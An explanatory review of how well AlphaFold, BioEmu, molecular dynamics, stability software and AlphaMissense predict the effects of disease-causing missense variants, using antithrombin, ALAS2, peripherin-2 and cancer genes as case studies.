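AlphaFold 2 predicted the normal protein well, with an RMSD of 0.86 Å from the crystal structure. It also predicted the native shape for all five variants. Garrido-Rodríguez and colleagues ran the program without templates, so unequal templates, which explained the interleukin receptor results, can't explain this one. They used a reduced sequence database, but the full database gave practically the same models in a check on the normal protein and the ten-residue insertion.

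The size of the predicted difference also did not reliably indicate whether the predicted change in shape was real. A crystal structure confirms the new shape of only one variant, the ten-residue insertion, and its predicted structure differed less from the wild-type model than that of Met283Val did.

### A new strand predicted as a helix

The ten-residue insertion is the clearest failure, because the prediction can be compared with the mutant's crystal structure. RCSB PDB's *4EB1* describes the patient, who had a clot in the lungs with no obvious trigger and a family history of thrombosis. In the crystal, the inserted residues form a new fourth strand in the central sheet. The reactive loop stays outside the sheet, as in the native shape, but the protein can't inhibit its target enzymes, probably because the inserted residues already fill the gap the loop would have to enter.

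AlphaFold 2 instead folded the insert into a small helix and left the five-stranded sheet unchanged. It also placed three neighbouring residues, 206 to 208, in a helix, although they belong to a strand in the crystal. Five of the ten inserted residues are valine or threonine, which are more common in strands than in helices, so the sequence gave some hint of a strand.

This error is hard to see in a whole-protein comparison. Without the flexible parts, the RMSD between the model and the mutant crystal structure is about 0.9 Å, barely more than between the wild-type model and the wild-type crystal structure. With every residue included, it is about 4 Å for the mutant, compared with 2.4 Å for the wild type.

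Garrido-Rodríguez and colleagues also compared which pairs of residues share hydrogen bonds. The insertion model shared only 26% of these pairs with the wild-type model, while the missense models shared 88 or 89%. The 26% may exaggerate the disruption, because an insertion shifts the number of every later residue and the same bond may then count as a different one. The insertion model shared 54% of its pairs with the mutant crystal structure, not far below the 60% that the wild-type model shared with its own crystal structure. Most of the predicted structure is probably right, but the mistake is in the part that stops the protein from working.

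AlphaFold 2's training data probably included the crystal structure, since the data ran to 2018 and the structure has been public since July 2012, according to PDBj (2012), the archive's Japanese branch. Garrido-Rodríguez and colleagues blame the balance of that archive, where a search for latent structures returned only 36 of 334 serpin entries. Another possible explanation is the alignment. Other serpins presumably lack a matching insert, so AlphaFold had almost no evolutionary evidence about those ten residues and strong evidence for a five-stranded sheet around them.

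### When a native prediction is correct

Arg79Cys, by contrast, removes an arginine that helps antithrombin hold heparin, a sugar chain that doctors also use as a drug. Heparin can make antithrombin up to 1,000 times more effective. The laboratory data show no evidence that the variant takes a new shape, so AlphaFold's native model of it may well be accurate. But the model can't show the lost function, because AlphaFold 2 can't include heparin. Someone who knew where heparin binds could locate the mutation on the normal structure and suspect the right cause without predicting the mutant's structure.

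Carriers of heparin-binding variants have the lowest risk of thrombosis among the types of deficiency in which the protein is present but faulty, according to *Identification and characterization of two SERPINC1 mutations causing congenital antithrombin deficiency*. A method that returns the same structure for Arg79Cys and Met283Val therefore can't help a doctor tell a milder defect from one that tends to be more severe.

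For Met283Val, the native model is more incomplete than wrong, because some of the molecules probably are native and the harm comes from those that have become latent. The model may be similarly incomplete for Pro112Ser and the four-residue insertion, whose molecules could be close to native before they join together. No crystal structure shows either variant as a single molecule, and the evidence that they form polymers is indirect.

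Garrido-Rodríguez and colleagues tested the joining step by using AlphaFold-Multimer, a version of AlphaFold 2 for complexes, to model pairs of molecules. It produced the same linked pair for both variants and for normal antithrombin, so its output did not distinguish the variants from the normal protein. In its models the two molecules swap one strand, whereas in a known crystal structure of a serpin pair they swap two.

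Rosetta energy scores did not separate the mechanisms either. All three missense variants scored as destabilising, with 5.9 for Pro112Ser, 2.3 for Arg79Cys and 1.9 for Met283Val. Arg79Cys scored as more destabilising than Met283Val, although Met283Val changes the protein's shape and Arg79Cys does not seem to.

### Simulating a change that takes weeks

Molecular dynamics simulates how a protein moves by calculating the forces on its atoms in steps of about a femtosecond (a millionth of a billionth of a second). It could in principle show a native serpin turning latent. Garrido-Rodríguez and colleagues simulated normal antithrombin and Met283Val for 1,000 nanoseconds, and listed a simulation time of 100 nanoseconds for the other four. They also ran some of the proteins at 40 °C and 100 °C, since heat makes even normal antithrombin change shape. In every simulation, the protein stayed close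 to its native starting structure.

The simulations were almost certain to show no change. If the switch takes two weeks on average, as it may in normal α₁-antitrypsin, the chance of seeing it in a 1,000-nanosecond simulation is below one in a trillion. For a mutant that switches 126 times faster, the chance is still only about one in ten billion. Even if heat cut the average to a millisecond, about 999 in 1,000 simulations would show no switch. The lack of change is therefore no evidence that the variants are stable or that the physics in the simulation is wrong.

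Garrido-Rodríguez and colleagues suggest much longer simulations on specialised computers, or methods that push the protein over its energy barriers. The 2017 study of serpin misfolding used a similar method on α₁-antitrypsin. It started from 12 unfolded structures of each variant and biased the simulations towards folding, using the native crystal structure as the target for the normal protein. This makes rare events feasible to simulate, but the researcher has to know the final structure beforehand. *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction* (Lee and Porter, 2026) reports the same limit for proteins that switch folds. Simulations have explored the path between two known shapes but have not discovered a new one.

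### A warning in the enzyme ALAS2

AlphaFold's confidence score can at least indicate that a region has no single reliable position. *Elucidating the Role of Human ALAS2 C-terminal Mutations* (Taylor, Ayres-Galhardo and Brown, 2024) examines ALAS2, the enzyme that starts making haem, the iron-carrying part of haemoglobin, in developing red blood cells. The enzyme's last 42 residues form a tail that limits its activity. Deletions and frameshifts there make ALAS2 overactive and cause one blood disease, while ten known missense variants in the region cause another, an inherited anaemia.

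In the crystal structure, the tail lies near the active site and can block access to it. AlphaFold-Multimer placed the tail somewhere quite different, but with low confidence (an average pLDDT of about 60). The low score is consistent with the crystal structure, in which the last nine residues are too disordered to see. Taylor and colleagues think the tail moves between several positions, so the crystal and the model may each show one of them. Whether or not they are right, the low score was a good reason not to judge a variant by what lies next to it in the model.

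The drop in the tail's pLDDT did not match the severity of the variants' effects in laboratory tests. The score fell to about 52 for V562A and 47 for M567I, and the tail was in a new place in each model. V562A, despite its higher score, unfolds at a temperature about 3 °C lower than the normal enzyme and has a shorter life in cells. M567I is as heat-stable as the normal enzyme when its cofactor is bound, and lasts longer in cells.

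Neither V562A nor M567I changes the enzyme's overall structure much. V562A is about twice as active as the normal enzyme when its ingredients are plentiful, but it binds one of them, succinyl-CoA, less tightly. In M567I, binding at one of the enzyme's two active sites seems to hinder binding at the other. These effects could plausibly cause disease, but the models show none of them. AlphaMissense did not make up for this, as it classified only two of the ten anaemia variants as pathogenic.

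Other proteins with several shapes get high pLDDT scores throughout. *Multiple disulfide‐bonded states confer extensive conformational diversity in fibrinogen* used AlphaFold 3 on part of a clotting protein whose molecules differ in which of their disulfide bonds (links between two cysteines) have formed. The study modelled all 32 combinations by replacing cysteines with alanines. The average pLDDT was 85.8 and varied by less than a point between most of the models, so it did not reflect the conformational diversity that the study reports.

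### Programs that predict several shapes

AlphaFold can sometimes produce a second shape if a researcher gives it a smaller alignment. Lee and Porter describe an engineered protein, Sa1 V90T, for which AlphaFold 2 predicts one fold from the full alignment and another when the alignment contains only one relative with that other fold. Since latent serpins were in the training data, a smaller alignment might also produce latent antithrombin. But the shape would then result from the choice of alignment, much as it resulted from active templates for kinases, and the model would not show whether a patient's mutation favours the latent shape.

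The trick also works poorly for shapes outside the training data, as with most of the fold-switching proteins that were new to AlphaFold. *Expanding Protein Structure Prediction into Conformational State Space* (Chakravarty, Miller and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of pro-interleukin-18, the inactive precursor of an immune signal. AlphaFold 2, AlphaFold 3 and BioEmu all produced structures more than 20 Å from the experimental one. With targeted edits to the alignment, both versions of AlphaFold later found a shape similar to the experimental structure without using that structure.

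BioEmu could in principle show a mutation shifting the balance between two shapes. *Assessing the Performance of BioEmu in Understanding Protein Dynamics* tested this on three proteins with known driver mutations, which help cause cancer, and passenger mutations, which merely accompany it. The size of the shift from the wild type did not distinguish drivers from passengers, and in two of the proteins some passengers caused larger shifts than drivers. In a second test, BioEmu produced both the ligand-bound and ligand-free shapes for nine of ten proteins, but it favoured the bound shape even though no ligand was present.

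BioEmu's results are mixed for mutations chosen to shift the balance between a protein's shapes. *Computational design of conformation-biasing mutations to alter protein functions* applied BioEmu to 24 variants of the enzyme LplA, which opens and closes, and found differences of less than 5% between them. BioEmu's predictions agreed well with experiments for selected variants of the SARS-CoV-2 spike protein, whose binding domain can point up or down. The team had picked variants for which its own method already made confident predictions, so they may have been easier to predict than average.

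BioEmu is designed to generate each shape as often as it would occur at equilibrium, after unlimited time. At equilibrium, normal antithrombin would be mostly latent or in some other six-stranded form, because those shapes are more stable. Even a perfect equilibrium predictor could therefore give much the same result for normal antithrombin and for Met283Val. Telling them apart would require predicting how fast each one switches to those shapes.

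*BioEmu2* (Gastegger, Foster and colleagues, 2026) describes the newest version, which does attempt to predict motion over time. It handles several chains and ligands together, so it could at least represent a serpin pair or bound heparin. In tests on adenylate kinase, an enzyme that closes around its ligands, the enzyme closed within 50 microseconds in about 40% of 50 simulated runs with the ligands present, and in none without them. AlphaFold 3 failed a similar test with cereblon.

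BioEmu2 learned its motions from molecular dynamics simulations, which rarely run long enough to capture slow changes. It reproduced only about half of the states seen in simulations of proteins and protein complexes. Gastegger and colleagues say its rates for slower rearrangements have not yet been shown to be accurate. Their longest runs covered 6.5 milliseconds, and two weeks is nearly 200 million times longer.

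Chakravarty and colleagues favour using a program like AlphaFold to propose possible shapes, then running simulations from each to estimate their relative energies. This has worked for the active and inactive arrangements of some kinases, but simulations started from BioEmu's structures failed for two proteins in which the important movements are in the side chains. Antithrombin is a better candidate than most proteins because crystal structures of both its native and latent forms already exist. The hard part would be calculating the energy barrier between the two forms for each new variant, since an error of 1 kcal/mol changes the predicted speed of the switch fivefold.

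## Peripherin-2 and the use of a predicted normal structure to locate variants

AlphaFold predicted the normal structure of antithrombin well, but not how the variants change it. Researchers who use only the predicted normal structure, to locate a variant, avoid most of the problems with mutant predictions. They often have no experimental structure to use instead. *SNPeffect 5.0* describes an analysis of 277,870 missense variants, of which only 33% fall in a part of a protein with a high-resolution experimental structure.

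Peripherin-2 is a good test of this approach. The protein shapes the stacks of light-sensitive discs in the retina's rods and cones, and variants in its gene cause several eye diseases. Retinitis pigmentosa mainly damages the outer retina, while pattern dystrophy and central areolar choroidal dystrophy damage the centre. The same variant can cause different diseases within one family.

In *Advancing genetic pathogenicity prediction with three-dimensional proteoform-phenotype analysis*, Sun, Velez and colleagues (2026) examined whether a variant's position in peripherin-2 could explain which disease a patient has. They started with 503 ClinVar variants of the peripherin-2 gene and kept those with good clinical evidence, including 46 pathogenic missense variants. They then placed these on the AlphaFold Database model of the protein.

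### Checking the map against a new structure

During the study, an experimental structure of human peripherin-2 bound to its partner protein ROM1 became available. It came from cryo-electron microscopy (cryo-EM), which reconstructs a protein's shape from images of many frozen molecules. The structure is too recent to have been in AlphaFold 2's training data.

The AlphaFold model matched the new structure well. The part of peripherin-2 that lies inside the disc has seven cysteines conserved across related proteins. Six form three disulfide bonds, which close off three loops. AlphaFold reproduced these loops, which older programs had modelled poorly. The seventh cysteine, at position 150, links one peripherin-2 molecule to another. Sun and colleagues compared features such as these loops, not the position of each side chain, so their check supports claims about a residue's general surroundings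 better than claims about a particular hydrogen bond.

The structure of the protein's tail is less certain. Peripherin-2 has 346 residues, but the cryo-EM coordinates stop at around residue 320 to 325 because the rest of the tail moves too much to be resolved. AlphaFold's model continues to the last residue, but AlphaFold always predicts a complete chain, so neither structure shows where the end of the tail is. Sun and colleagues nevertheless write that AlphaFold overcame the limits of the experiment, and they quote no pLDDT for the tail. A variant there may still disrupt a known binding site, but its neighbours in the model are poor evidence of what it touches.

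### Where the variants fall and which disease they cause

The variants seem scattered along the sequence, but many of them form groups on the three-dimensional model.

| Disease | Pathogenic missense variants | Main location on the model | Proposed cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retinitis pigmentosa | 22 | The core of the part inside the disc, and a loop closed by a disulfide bond | The protein is unstable and the cell destroys it |
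| Pattern dystrophy | 10 | The surface where two molecules join | The mutant survives but assembles wrongly |
| Central areolar choroidal dystrophy | 3 | The opposite surface | The mutant loses contact with some other molecule |

The other 11 variants cause cone or cone-rod dystrophy, or more than one disease.

If the proposed causes are right, adding a healthy copy of the gene could help a patient who has too little peripherin-2, but it might do little for one whose mutant protein survives and interferes with the normal protein.

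The pathogenic variants were more deeply buried than 52 missense variants of uncertain significance. On average, 24% of the residue's surface was exposed to water at the sites of pathogenic variants, compared with 37% at the sites of uncertain ones. The estimated loss of stability was nearly the same in both groups, with an average ΔΔG of 0.71 kcal/mol for the pathogenic variants and 0.78 kcal/mol for the uncertain ones (positive values mean less stable).

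The uncertain group probably includes some harmful variants, so this comparison may understate how well burial separates harmful variants from harmless ones, and it doesn't show that stability is irrelevant. Among the pathogenic variants, those with a ΔΔG above 2 were mostly deep in the core and tended to cause retinitis pigmentosa. Those on the surface usually had a ΔΔG near zero and tended to cause disease in the central retina.

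Sun and colleagues then looked at 31 patients with variants in this gene from two eye centres. They report that the disease of every patient with a known pathogenic missense variant matched the map. This is a limited test because some of the variants, such as R172W and G208D, had helped to define the map's groups. Finding the same disease in new patients confirms what those variants do, but doesn't test whether the map works for variants it has never included. The experts who judged the matches also knew each patient's symptoms. One patient with a variant in the pattern dystrophy group had cone-rod dystrophy instead, which the team attributed to a second mutation in another gene.

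The uncertain variants fit the pattern less well. Nine of them lie on the surface associated with central areolar choroidal dystrophy, but eight of those nine came from patients with features of pattern dystrophy. The known pathogenic variants for pattern dystrophy had all been on the opposite side. To explain this, Sun and colleagues suggest that losing a positive charge on this surface leads to choroidal dystrophy, and disturbing a negative one leads to pattern dystrophy. The idea is plausible, but they formed it after seeing these variants, so it needs testing on new ones.

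### The comparison with AlphaMissense

AlphaMissense classified 38 of the 46 pathogenic variants as pathogenic, two as ambiguous and six as benign. One of those six was R172W, which causes central areolar choroidal dystrophy. R172W lies in a charged patch on the surface of the predicted structure, which gives a reason to suspect that it is harmful.

The study doesn't show that the map is better at telling harmful variants from harmless ones. Sun and colleagues used no benign controls, because people in population databases may develop eye disease later in life, so they can't say how often either method would flag a harmless variant. They also don't report how many of the 46 variants would meet the map's test for high risk, which requires a deeply buried residue with less than 15% of its surface exposed. That test would miss R172W and other harmful variants on the surface.

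They also count K135E as an AlphaMissense error. AlphaMissense scored it 0.17, in the benign range, but it lies near the choroidal dystrophy group, and a patient who carries it has features of that disease. However, K135E is still a variant of uncertain significance, and one case doesn't prove that it causes the disease. The map's clearest advantage is that it suggests how a variant causes harm and which disease may follow, neither of which AlphaMissense predicts.

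### What a variant's position can show

Before AlphaFold 2 existed, researchers were already asking how far to trust predicted structures. Ittisoponpisan, Islam and colleagues (2019) introduced Missense3D in *Can Predicted Protein 3D Structures Provide Reliable Insights* and tested it on both experimental structures and homology models, which copy the backbone of a related protein with a known structure.

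Missense3D swaps the side chain in the normal structure, rearranges the side chains within 5 Å and leaves the backbone fixed. It then checks for 16 kinds of damage and flags the variant if it finds any. The table lists the main kinds and whether each check still worked on models based on the structures of distantly related proteins.

| Change | Why it may be harmful | Works on rough models? |
|---|---|---|
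| A charged or water-loving side chain enters the core | It has no suitable partner there | Yes |
| A proline enters the core, or another residue replaces a buried glycine | The backbone may no longer fit | Yes |
| A cavity grows or shrinks by at least 70 Å³ | The core packs badly, or a pocket changes size | Yes |
| A disulfide bond breaks | The fold loses a strong link | Less well |
| A buried hydrogen bond or salt bridge breaks | The fold loses a weaker link | Less well |
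| The new side chain overlaps its neighbours | The surrounding structure has to shift | Less well |

The checks that remain reliable need only the approximate position of the backbone, while the others depend on exact distances between atoms. For example, the disease mutation Cys52Arg in the enzyme alpha-galactosidase breaks a disulfide bond. The bond's two sulfur atoms are 2.1 Å apart in the crystal structure and 2.0 Å apart in a good homology model. In a poorer model they are 4.0 Å apart, so Missense3D did not detect the bond and missed the damage.

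On experimental structures, Missense3D flagged 40% of 1,965 disease variants and 11% of 2,134 apparently harmless ones. If half of a group of variants are harmful, a flag raises a variant's probability of being harmful from 50% to 78%, while no flag lowers it only to 40%. Broken disulfide bonds were about 25 times as common among the disease variants as among the harmless ones. Missense3D does not flag a water-avoiding side chain introduced on the surface because that change, though it sounds damaging, was more common among the harmless variants.

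The results changed little on 1,052 homology models, where Missense3D classified 88% of variants the same way as on the experimental structures. The typical backbone error ranged from 0.9 Å for models based on close relatives to 2.8 Å for those based on distant ones. AlphaFold 2's median error of 1.0 Å in the 102 crystal structures is near the lower end of that range, so these checks should work well on its confident predictions. Ittisoponpisan and colleagues also added 1 Å to the usual distance limits for bonds to allow for errors in the models. This reduces the effect of small side-chain errors, but it doesn't help when a side chain points the wrong way.

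The newer *MOKCa-3D database* applies similar checks to more than 1.2 million cancer mutations on AlphaFold 2 models. It counts a water-avoiding side chain on the surface as disruptive, but given the 2019 result, that alone is a poor reason to suspect a mutation.

### Active sites and partner proteins

To judge how close a variant is to an active site, a researcher has to know where the site is. AlphaFold 2 leaves out ligands and metals, but programs can search a model for pockets. In *A structural biology community assessment of AlphaFold2 applications*, Akdel, Pires and colleagues (2022) tested this on 225 proteins with known binding sites. When the residues around a predicted pocket had an average pLDDT above 90, the pocket matched the real site about as well as one found on an experimental structure. Pockets with lower confidence usually didn't match a real site.

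They also showed how to recognise a metal site in a model that lacks the metal. DEGS1 is an enzyme linked to leukodystrophy, a disease of the brain's white matter, and neither it nor any close relative had an experimental structure. The team searched known structures for three residues arranged as they are in the AlphaFold model and found another enzyme, whose active site holds two metal ions. The histidines that hold those ions have clear counterparts in DEGS1, so a researcher could suspect a mutation in one of those counterparts.

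Partner proteins are harder to deal with because the peripherin-2 model contains only one chain. The surface where two molecules join therefore looks like any other exposed surface. Sun and colleagues could interpret variants there because earlier experiments had shown what the surface does. Without that knowledge, someone could dismiss those variants as harmless, as they could a variant at glutamate 421 in the catalase.

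Predicting the whole complex can help, but it adds another source of error. *Topological Learning Prediction of Virus-like Particle Stoichiometry and Stability* (2025) cites a test of software that predicts how mutations affect binding between proteins. The software's typical error was 8.6% larger with AlphaFold complexes than with experimental ones. This average increase is modest, but many of the AlphaFold complexes contained large errors, and AlphaFold's confidence score for the fit between chains (ipTM) didn't identify them.

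### Stability software on predicted maps

Programs that estimate ΔΔG from a normal structure can use an AlphaFold model instead of an experimental one. Akdel and colleagues ran two large tests of whether this makes the estimates less accurate.

The first test used 2,648 mutations with laboratory-measured effects on stability, spread across 121 proteins. Across 11 programs, estimates of these effects were about as accurate with AlphaFold 2 models as with experimental structures. Homology models gave clearly worse results when the template protein shared less than 40% of its sequence with the target.

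The other test used data on 117,135 mutations in 33 proteins, from experiments that measure how nearly every possible substitution affects a protein's function. The programs FoldX, Rosetta and DynaMut2 did at least as well on the AlphaFold 2 models as on the experimental structures. AlphaFold 2 had probably trained on many of those structures, which would make the test easier. However, FoldX could do about as well in regions with no experimental structure.

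The estimates agreed less well with experiments in regions with a pLDDT below 50. This may be partly biological, because many of these regions have no fixed structure and tolerate mutations better. They therefore offer little basis for calculating how much a mutation disrupts a fold. *MTR3D‐AF2* reports a similar problem with a score based on how well the area around a residue tolerates missense variants. In regions of low pLDDT, the scores of pathogenic and benign variants largely overlapped.

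Researchers usually set a pLDDT cutoff higher than 50. *Predicted mechanistic impacts of human protein missense variants* applied FoldX to all human AlphaFold 2 models, but only where the pLDDT was above 70, which still gave 208 million estimates. The *MOKCa-3D database* includes residues with a pLDDT of 60 or more because these can be reliable within a well-structured region, which added about 85,000 mutations.

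DEGS1 shows both the value and the limits of such estimates. A280V, a disease variant known to destabilise the enzyme, had a predicted ΔΔG of 3.7 kcal/mol. Two other pathogenic variants had values above 1.5, and the benign ones were predicted to have little effect. But R133W, which is probably pathogenic, had a predicted ΔΔG of −0.4. Akdel and colleagues think it causes disease without destabilising the enzyme, so the estimate may well be correct.

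### Newer tests in cancer genes

*Using AI-predicted protein structures as a reference to predict loss-of-function activity* (Gnanaolivu and Hart, 2024) compared AlphaFold 2 models with experimental structures of four proteins linked to breast cancer. It measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen harmful variant gets a worse score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect method gives 1. The table shows the results with FoldX.

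| Part of the protein | AUC with the AlphaFold 2 model | AUC with the experimental structure |
|---|---|---|
| BRCA1, BRCT domain, one structure | 0.861 | 0.847 |
| BRCA1, BRCT domain, another structure | 0.842 | 0.835 |
| BRCA2, DNA-binding domain | 0.836 | 0.830 |

Gnanaolivu and Hart call AlphaFold's advantage significant, but it is too small to matter in practice. Their error margins of about 0.003 also look too narrow for the number of variants, and seem to apply to the average of 200 resamples of the same data. It is fairer to say that the two kinds of structure did equally well. This is still a good result for AlphaFold, although it could use templates and had probably trained on most of these structures.

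The table leaves out two structures of BRCA2 bound to other molecules, which Gnanaolivu and Hart excluded because AlphaFold 2's models of BRCA2 in them were off by 6.4 and 9.3 Å. The favourable comparison therefore applies only to models already known to be roughly right, a selection that a researcher with no experimental structure could not have made.

An AlphaFold model can give better results than an experimental structure without being more accurate. *Mass Balance Approximation of Unfolding Improves Potential-Like Methods for Protein Stability Predictions* (2025) found that two machine-learning programs, ESM-IF1 and Pythia, predicted stability better from AlphaFold models than from X-ray structures. More than 90% of the structures used to train them were AlphaFold models, so they had probably adapted to the quirks of those models.

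Locating a variant on a good predicted structure also doesn't guarantee a useful judgment of its effect. Keskin Karakoyun, Yüksel and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of AlphaFold structure-based protein stability prediction on missense variations in cancer*, tested five stability programs on variants in 26 genes linked to hereditary cancer. Three of the programs used AlphaFold models and two used only the sequence. Four of the five had AUCs between 0.61 and 0.72, and the fifth did little better than guessing. Limiting the test to high-confidence regions didn't help; the corresponding range was 0.60 to 0.68.

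In the same test, the pLDDT of the affected residue in the normal protein had an AUC of 0.85, better than any of the programs. It did well because several of these proteins have long disordered regions, where most substitutions do little damage, so a high pLDDT indicates that a residue is in a part of the protein where damage is more likely. But this pLDDT is the same for every substitution at a given position, so it can't distinguish a mild change from a severe one. The change in pLDDT after a mutation is a different measure, and a poor guide to stability.

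Stability estimates can be more accurate when researchers consider only one folded region. *In Silico Assessment of SYNGAP1 Missense Variant Pathogenicity* studied a brain protein linked to intellectual disability and epilepsy. In the protein's structured part, a combination of Rosetta and FoldX had a balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on pathogenic and benign variants) of 0.865. ESM1b, a language model that uses only the sequence, scored 0.866.

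### How often harmless variants look harmful

It is easy to find something suspicious about a variant in a detailed structure. Sen, Anishchenko and colleagues (2022) studied 553 human proteins that had neither an experimental structure nor a close relative with one. Predicted structures are most useful for such proteins. In *Characterizing and explaining the impact of disease-associated mutations in proteins*, they report that they could explain 80% of the disease mutations in their collection.

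Their main analysis covered 1,317 positions with disease mutations where AlphaFold's pLDDT was above 70. They counted a mutation as explained if it met any of three conditions:

- it was within 5 Å of a predicted binding site, a predicted contact surface or a conserved residue
- FoldX gave it a ΔΔG above 1 kcal/mol
- MutPred2, a program that scores variants directly, rated it pathogenic.

The first condition covered 796 positions. Stability added 227 and MutPred2 another 8, for a total of 1,031, or 78%.

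This finding is stronger evidence if few harmless variants meet the same conditions. Sen and colleagues looked at 998 positions with polymorphisms, which are variants with no known link to disease.

| Feature | Disease mutations | Polymorphisms |
|---|---|---|
| In or near a predicted functional site | 60% | 41% |
| ΔΔG above 1 kcal/mol | 59% | 26% |
| Buried | 42% | 22% |
| Rated pathogenic by MutPred2 | 67% | 15% |

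Every feature was more common among the disease mutations, so the map is informative. But being near a functional site, which explained the most mutations, separated the groups least. This is partly because the definition is broad and relies on predicted sites, some of which may not exist.

Sen and colleagues don't report how many polymorphisms met at least one of the three conditions. It must be at least 41%, since that many were near a functional site. If the conditions were independent, the figure would be

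1 − (0.59 × 0.74 × 0.85) = 63%.

The same calculation for the disease mutations gives 95%, well above the actual 78%, so the conditions clearly overlap. The true figure for polymorphisms is probably between 41% and 63%. If half of a group of variants are harmful, finding such an "explanation" for one of them raises the probability that it is harmful from 50% to between 55% and 66%.

The team found explanations for another 93 mutations by adding models from RoseTTAFold, another structure-prediction program. Some of these explanations are probably right, but checking a second model also makes it more likely that a harmless variant will look harmful. A specific finding, such as a broken disulfide bond that both models show, is much stronger evidence than a mutation's proximity to a predicted site.

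### What a structure adds to the sequence

Programs that score variants from sequences already use much of the evidence behind an AlphaFold model. Jagota, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-protein transfer learning substantially improves disease variant prediction*, measured how much the model adds to such scores. Their program, CPT-1, combines the sequence-based scores EVE and ESM-1v with alignments of related proteins from other vertebrates and information from AlphaFold 2 structures. They trained it on laboratory measurements from only five proteins and tested it on 24,155 ClinVar variants in 1,298 genes.

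CPT-1 uses the structure in two ways. First, it runs ProteinMPNN, a protein-design program that estimates which amino acids suit each position in a structure. Second, it uses the AlphaFold model to find which residues touch the affected one. It keeps only the related sequences that have the human amino acids at two of those neighbouring positions, and counts how often the new amino acid appears in them. An amino acid that is common in the same surroundings is less likely to be harmful.

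When set to detect 95% of pathogenic variants, CPT-1 correctly identified 68% of the benign ones, compared with 55% for EVE and 27% for ESM-1v. The AlphaFold features contributed only a small part of this improvement, and the vertebrate alignments contributed much more.

The individual features show the same difference. A residue's pLDDT and its number of contacts in the AlphaFold model each had an AUC of 0.69, while the share of 100 vertebrate species with the usual human amino acid at that position had an AUC of 0.865. The pLDDT result is well below the 0.85 from the 26 cancer genes, so the cancer result shouldn't be taken as typical.

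Results from other programs are similar. Gerasimavicius, Teichmann and Marsh (2025), in *Leveraging protein structural information to improve variant effect prediction*, point out that the best recent programs all use structural information, but that removing it usually reduces their performance only a little. For example, ESCOTT adds structural features to GEMME, an older sequence-based method. It agreed better with laboratory measurements than GEMME did, but was slightly worse at telling pathogenic variants from apparently benign ones.

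A likely reason is that buried residues that touch many others are usually conserved too, so sequence-based programs have often already detected their importance.

A structure may add more for variants that give a protein a harmful new activity or make it interfere with the normal copy. Gerasimavicius and colleagues note that nearly all programs do worse on these variants, which often lie close together in the folded protein. The program DeMAG uses this clustering by adjusting a variant's score according to the clinical classes of its neighbours, and its developers report better results. Sun and colleagues did something similar by hand when they grouped peripherin-2 variants by disease. But the approach needs a protein with many known disease variants, and only 40 of the 553 proteins that Sen and colleagues studied had more than ten.

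## AlphaMissense and the clinical classification of variants

Programs such as CPT-1 and DeMAG use a structure predicted by AlphaFold as one of several inputs, whereas AlphaMissense reuses AlphaFold 2's neural network. Google DeepMind retrained the network to estimate how likely a missense variant is to cause disease. It has released scores for all 216 million possible substitutions in about 19,000 human proteins (Nguyen, Lee and colleagues, *AlphaMissenseR*, 2025), so a laboratory can look up almost any variant in seconds.

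### From AlphaFold 2 to a pathogenicity score

DeepMind first trained the network on two tasks at once. One was the usual structure prediction. The other was to estimate how probable each of the twenty amino acids was at hidden positions in an alignment. Gerasimavicius and colleagues explain that both tasks use the same Evoformer, so what the network learns about structure can also improve its estimates of the hidden amino acids.

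In outline, the raw score for a variant compares two of these probabilities:

s = ln[P(usual amino acid) / P(new amino acid)].

Suppose the network gives leucine a probability of 60% at some position, isoleucine 20% and aspartate 0.1%. Replacing leucine with the similar isoleucine then scores ln 3, or 1.1, while replacing it with aspartate scores ln 600, or 6.4.

DeepMind then fine-tuned the network on variants labelled by how common they are rather than by clinical diagnosis. The benign examples were variants found in humans or other primates, since a variant that spreads through a population is seldom very harmful. The "pathogenic" examples were an equal number of variants that nobody had observed. DeepMind matched the two groups by the three-letter DNA sequence around each mutation, because neighbouring letters affect how often a mutation arises. Rare variants counted for less in training,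 since some are rare because they do harm.

Nguyen and colleagues call these "weak labels", and many of them must be wrong. According to Gerasimavicius and colleagues, about 9 million of the 70 million possible human missense variants have been observed. Most of the other 61 million are probably missing by chance, and many are harmless. The network can still learn from the labels because harmful variants make up a larger share of the unobserved group than of the observed one.

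DeepMind converted AlphaMissense's raw scores to a scale from 0 to 1 with a logistic regression on ClinVar data, according to EMBL-EBI's *Understanding pathogenicity scores from AlphaMissense*. Scores below 0.34 count as likely benign, those above 0.564 as likely pathogenic, and those in between as uncertain. The conversion keeps the variants in the same order, so ClinVar influenced the converted scores and the cut-offs but not how the variants rank.

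### Why a score can work where a mutant structure fails

AlphaFold's structure training hardly penalised it for predicting the same structure for a mutant and the wild type. But AlphaMissense was fine-tuned to score common variants differently from unobserved ones, so it had to learn what distinguishes them.

The score also draws directly on evolutionary evidence that a predicted structure doesn't show. If nearly all of a protein's relatives have an arginine at some position, the network will give every other amino acid there a low probability, and any substitution will score high. This works even if the mutation leaves the fold intact. In one form of Tay–Sachs disease, for example, a mutation replaces an arginine in the active site of hexosaminidase A, but an accurate model of the mutant protein might look almost normal.

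AlphaMissense does not output mutant structures and was not fine-tuned on any, so its success is not evidence that AlphaFold models them correctly. Among variants of the interleukin receptors, AlphaMissense separated the disease variants from the benign ones fairly well, while AlphaFold 3's models did not separate them at all.

The AlphaMissense score may not depend much on structure, since the program is one of those that lose little accuracy without structural information. *Compressing the collective knowledge of ESM into a single protein language model* reports state-of-the-art results on several benchmarks of variant effects after training several sequence-only models on one another's most confident predictions.

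### Tests on newly classified variants

The largest independent test comes from the Critical Assessment of Genome Interpretation (CAGI), a recurring challenge for programs that interpret genetic variants. In *Critical assessment of missense variant effect predictors on disease-relevant variant data* (Rastogi, Chung and colleagues, 2025), the organisers compared 60 predictors on 6,103 pathogenic and 4,353 benign variants in 2,115 genes. All the variants had entered clinical databases between November 2021 and April 2023, and none affected the same codon (the three DNA letters that encode one amino acid) as a variant classified earlier. This made it harder for a predictor to score well by memorising known cases.

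| Predictor | What it uses | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| ClinPred and MetaRNN | Other predictors' scores and the variant's frequency in the population | 0.92 |
| VARITY_R | Other predictors' scores, but not frequency | 0.88 |
| AlphaMissense | Its own network only | 0.88 |
| Simple baseline | The share of the gene's earlier classified variants that were pathogenic | 0.74 |

AlphaMissense had the highest AUC of any predictor that does not combine other predictors' scores, though MutPred2, VEST4 and several others were within a few percentage points.

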